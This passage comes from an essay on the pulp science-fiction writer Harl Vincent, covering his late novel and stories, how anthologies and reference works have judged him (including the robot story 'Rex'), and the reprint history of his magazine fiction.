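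Paperback Warrior's *The Doomsday Planet* (2025) describes what they find there. Two factions ruined Ormin long ago in a nuclear war. The descendants of one live under a dome, and those of the other in tunnels. Apdar, from the domed city, has predicted that another body will strike the planet and kill everyone, and he is sending out the pulse so that they will sleep through it. The leader of the tunnel people tells Donley that the prediction is wrong. Donley finds Mera among the sleepers and starts waking them with the tunnel people's help, while three crewmen who have committed a robbery cause trouble. The planet suffers upheavals but survives. At the end, a being who watches over it praises the two peoples for agreeing to live together.

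The SF Encyclopedia classes the book as a planetary romance, an adventure set mainly on an exotic alien world. Much of it would have been familiar to Vincent's readers of 1928, because "The Ambassador from Mars" also has a people driven underground and a planet facing destruction. But the creatures in that story's caverns are monsters that the hero helps kill, while the novel's hero needs the tunnel people, who are right about the danger.

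Paperback Warrior interprets the book as a warning about big government, nuclear weapons and violence between classes and races, and rates it an average, easy read. SFBook calls the heartbeat its best idea and describes the rest as about thirty years out of date, including the "etherships" and "optophones". The peace between the two peoples supports part of Paperback Warrior's interpretation, but big government is harder to find in the plot, unless Apdar counts as an example.

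The novel sold well enough to get a second printing, which Author Wars dates to March 1968. By then Vincent had also published a short story, "Invader", in the September 1967 issue of *If*. Its editor, Frederik Pohl, had edited *Astonishing Stories* and *Super Science Stories* in 1940, when the two magazines bought a total of four stories from Vincent.

Vincent died in Los Angeles on 5 May 1968, aged 74. Forrest J. Ackerman, a literary agent, a collector and the city's best-known science-fiction fan, wrote his obituary for *Nebula Award Stories Four* (1969), an anthology built around the award's winners. Author Wars' *In Memoriam* lists hardback and paperback editions of the anthology from both American and British publishers, so the obituary reached readers well beyond Ackerman's own circle.

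Two more stories came out after his death, "The Lethal Planetoid" in *Spaceway* (January 1969) and "Space Storm" in *Famous Science Fiction* (spring 1969). *Spaceway* belonged to William Crawford, who had printed Vincent's "Synthetic" in his small magazine *Marvel Tales* in 1934. The SF Encyclopedia says that the late stories included several reprints but doesn't identify them. "Invader", "The Lethal Planetoid" and "Space Storm" match no earlier titles in the bibliographies, so unless an editor renamed an old story, they were probably new to print, though Vincent could have written any of them years before. The clearest reprint from this period is "Prowler of the Wastelands", which the anthology *Strange Signposts* included in 1966.

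## How anthologists and reference works have judged him

Readers of the 1930s sent the magazines many letters about the stories, but even warm letters about Vincent would be weak evidence of how they rated him against other writers. Harry Bates, who edited *Astounding* until 1933, recalled that the fans who wrote to him were little help because they were "indiscriminately enraptured with everything". He wrote this in a foreword to Rogers's *A Requiem for Astounding* (1964), a fan's history of the magazine.

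The covers are better evidence, because publishers used them to advertise names they thought would sell. The March 1933 cover advertised stories by Arthur J. Burks, Vincent and Murray Leinster, in smaller billing than Jack Williamson's "Salvage in Space". The February 1934 cover had Vincent's name and the title "Lost City of Mars". In January 1940, Campbell gave the cover painting to "Neutral Vessel". Three editors in a row evidently thought Vincent would help sell copies. This supports the SF Encyclopedia's statement that he was popular, for which it cites no letters or polls.

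He doesn't seem to have been one of the magazine's stars, though. According to Rogers, Bates paid everybody at least two cents a word, when most pulps paid one cent or less. Rogers names only Ray Cummings and Leinster as getting as much as four cents.

Bates also admitted that he sometimes bought stories he didn't want, either to fill an issue or to keep a writer from giving up on science fiction. That might explain one or two of the eleven he bought from Vincent, but probably not all. Most of his writers knew so little science that he had to add it to their stories himself, and Vincent, as an engineer, would at least have saved him that work.

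### Why editors keep choosing "Rex"

Vincent had published nothing for more than twenty years when Sam Moskowitz, an anthologist and historian of science-fiction fandom, included "Rex" in *The Coming of the Robots*. Collier Books published the paperback in February 1963. The book has only ten stories, according to FantLab, including Eando Binder's "I, Robot", Lester del Rey's "Helen O'Loy" and Isaac Asimov's "Runaround". "Rex" takes up about 28 pages, and only the stories by Asimov and John Wyndham are longer. The next story is by F. Orlin Tremaine, who had bought "Rex" for *Astounding*.

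Moskowitz had room for so few stories that he must have rated this one fairly highly. The book also sold steadily. Author Wars' *The Coming of the Robots* records a third printing in 1966, and a fourth followed in 1968, the year Vincent died. Moskowitz returned to Vincent in *Strange Signposts*, the 1966 anthology he edited with Roger Elwood, which reprinted "Prowler of the Wastelands".

Rogers published his history the year after *The Coming of the Robots* and said much less about Vincent. He lists "Wanderer of Infinity" (March 1933) among the stories from Bates's time that had vanished into oblivion, which he calls "well deserved in most cases", without saying whether Vincent's story was an exception. The list also includes stories by Williamson, Edmond Hamilton and Clifford Simak, who all had long careers, so Rogers was judging the early magazine more than any one writer.

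In his account of the June 1934 issue, he praises Leinster's "Sidewise in Time" and a Frank K. Kelly story about early space flight, then dwells on the announcement of a new E. E. Smith serial, but he doesn't mention "Rex". For January 1940, he discusses the painting for "Neutral Vessel", which disappointed him at first glance, but doesn't discuss the story.

Vincent sold *Astounding* 24 stories, yet the index to Rogers's book lists only four pages for him, two of which reproduce covers. Nat Schachner, another regular under Bates and Tremaine, has 26 pages. Rogers warned readers that he was writing from affection and that nobody could discuss all of the roughly 2,100 stories the magazine had printed. He had also discovered *Astounding* at eleven, with the August 1934 issue, two months after "Rex" appeared. Vincent's stories evidently weren't among those Rogers remembered with love, though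 the limited coverage doesn't mean that he thought Vincent was bad.

"Wanderer of Infinity" didn't stay in oblivion. In the 1970s Tony Goodstone reprinted it in *The Pulps: Fifty Years of American Pop Culture*.

"Rex" got its most prestigious reprint in *Machines That Think*, a 627-page anthology edited by Asimov, the literary scholar Patricia Warrick and the anthologist Martin H. Greenberg. The Asimov Wiki dates the first edition to 1983, but other lists give January 1984. Worlds Without End also lists British editions from Allen Lane in 1984 and Penguin in 1985.

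The editors put "Rex" under the heading "First Robot Stories", between Wyndham's "The Lost Machine" and Asimov's own "Robbie". Ambrose Bierce's "Moxon's Master" appears earlier in the book as a nineteenth-century robot story, and a section on Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics comes later. This arrangement makes "Rex" part of the history that led up to Asimov. Vincent himself had put robots into "Gray Denim" four years before "Rex", so the editors presumably meant the heading loosely.

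Wings Books later reissued the anthology as *War with the Robots*, with a subtitle crediting the stories to "the Greatest Names in 20th Century Science Fiction". Vincent must have been one of the least familiar of these writers.

Author Wars' *Rex* lists two more anthologies that include the story, *The Monster Book of Monsters* (1988) and the British Library's *Menace of the Machine: The Rise of AI in Classic Science Fiction* (2019). Over 56 years, editors have presented it as a story about robots, thinking machines, monsters and AI. All four anthologies have a theme, and an editor could choose "Rex" as an early example of a machine seizing power without having any opinion of Vincent's other work. Inclusion in a book of the best science fiction of the 1930s would have been stronger evidence of his standing.

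### The encyclopedias

Everett and Richard Bleiler's *Science-Fiction: The Gernsback Years* (1998) is a reference guide to the genre magazines from 1926 to 1936, a period that includes most of Vincent's fiction but ends before his return in 1938. The Bleilers set out to cover these magazines completely, so they would have included him whatever they thought of him.

The fullest general verdict comes from the SF Encyclopedia, which last updated its entry on him in September 2025. It describes his work as "vigorous but ultimately disorganized" and notes his liking for menaces from underground. Its examples of overcomplicated plots are "The Menace from Below", its sequel and "Tanks Under the Sea", all published between July 1929 and January 1931. It describes the plot of only one later work, the 1966 novel. The entry doesn't discuss any story that Tremaine or Campbell bought, and it doesn't mention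 "Rex".

"High-Frequency War", which Campbell printed in 1940, is a fair test of the charge that Vincent's plots are disorganized. If a plot is disorganized, removing a part should not harm the rest. Here, the enemy agents would have no reason to tie up the engineer without the overloaded generator. If the tramp had not lost his memory, there would be no missing scientist to return and defeat the agents, whose own use of the power cures him. The tramp's collapse outside his own laboratory is a huge coincidence, but it makes the plot unlikely rather than disorganized, and Vincent uses nearly everything he sets up.

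"The Seventh Generation", from 1929, is much worse. It drops its two beams after they get the hero to Florida and turns to a romance, a family curse and a dream. This story deserves the SF Encyclopedia's verdict. The encyclopedia may well be right about Vincent's early stories, but at least one later story is better constructed than the entry suggests.

*Robots*, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's survey of the theme, gives one sentence to "Rex", noting that the robot is about to remake humanity in its own image when its regime falls. The survey groups it with other early pulp stories that present robots ambivalently. In one, from 1928, a mechanical nurse is helpful but can't replace a mother's love, and in another, from 1931, an automaton has designs on its inventor's daughter. According to the survey, writers soon became more sympathetic, and its first example is a February 1935 story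 in which peaceful robots meet hostile humans. On this account, "Rex" came near the end of a phase, and the survey doesn't credit Vincent with starting anything.

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Paranoia* gives Vincent a little more credit, for "Parasite" (*Amazing*, July 1935), in which invading aliens attach themselves to people and control their thoughts. It lists the story as an early example of the theme in the science-fiction magazines, together with a 1931 story by Hamilton about aliens who already own the Earth. "Parasite" appeared sixteen years before Robert Heinlein's *The Puppet Masters*, the best-known book about parasites of this kind, but the survey doesn't suggest that Heinlein had read Vincent.

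The survey distinguishes stories about paranoia from the far more common stories that only have a paranoid outlook, and it places most of its examples in the second group. It also includes a warning against assuming that the author of a paranoid story is paranoid. The warning is sensible in Vincent's case, since "Parasite" is a poor guide to his state of mind, as "Rex" is to his opinion of machines.

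References differ on some details. The SF Encyclopedia says he published "frequently" in *Argosy*, which seems to have bought only two stories from him. The word fits *Amazing* and *Astounding*, which come next in the same sentence, and may have been meant for the whole group. The encyclopedia also says the villain of "The Menace from Below" plans to put parts of human brains into the ape-men's minds, whereas the long retelling on the *Amazing Stories* website describes an exchange of whole minds.

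### What stayed in print

According to the SF Encyclopedia, little of Vincent's shorter work appeared in book form before this century. The bibliographies support this, listing only three reprints before 2001 apart from the anthologies that included "Rex", "Prowler of the Wastelands" and "Wanderer of Infinity". The British publisher Swan included "Life Inside a Wall" in *The Moon Conquerors* in 1943. Utopian Publications of London issued "Master of Dreams" as a chapbook, a thin paperback with a single story, in 1946. Starmont reprinted the *Argosy* serial, "Red Twilight", in 1991.

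Much more has come out since. The table shows the main books of his magazine fiction, leaving out anthologies.

| Year | Book or series | Where the stories first appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 1946 | *Master of Dreams* | *Amazing*, 1934 |
| 1991 | *Red Twilight*, in a volume with *World's End* | *Argosy*, 1931 |
| 2009 | *The Copper-Clad World* | *Astounding*, 1931 |
| 2011 | *Harl Vincent Resurrected* | *Astounding*, 1930 to 1933 |
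| 2013 to 2023 | Ten books from Armchair Fiction | *Amazing*, its *Quarterly* and *Science Wonder Stories*, 1928 to 1933 |

The SF Encyclopedia's list of his books omits two of these, the 1991 volume and *Harl Vincent Resurrected*, so a reader relying on it would miss the largest collection of his stories.

Greg Fowlkes edited *Harl Vincent Resurrected* for Resurrected Press. It contains only the eleven Vincent stories that Bates printed in *Astounding*, from "Old Crompton's Secret" to "Wanderer of Infinity". Fowlkes was probably not choosing Vincent's best work, since the collection stops at March 1933 and leaves out "Rex".

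Copyright is the most likely explanation. Under American law then, copyright in a magazine story lasted 28 years and ended unless somebody renewed it. For a story from 1930, renewal was due around 1958, when Clayton's company had been out of business for about 25 years and Vincent had long since stopped publishing. If nobody renewed the copyright, anyone could reprint the story without asking or paying. Project Gutenberg, which offers free electronic texts of mostly out-of-copyright works, has a page of Vincent's work, and volunteers have recorded some of it for the free audiobook site LibriVox.

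Reprinting a free text is cheap, so a new edition shows only that a publisher expected a few people to want it. Moskowitz had to leave out other writers to include "Rex", but a small press can add an old story to its catalogue without rejecting anyone. Eight of the ten Armchair books also pair Vincent's story with another work, which may be what some buyers wanted.

The reprints have still made his work much easier to find than it was when Rogers wrote. *Subterrania* (2022), for example, contains both "The Menace from Below" and its sequel. The first story of the "Gray Denim" trilogy is in the 2011 collection and "Power" is in a 2013 Armchair book, but neither includes the last story, "Master Control".
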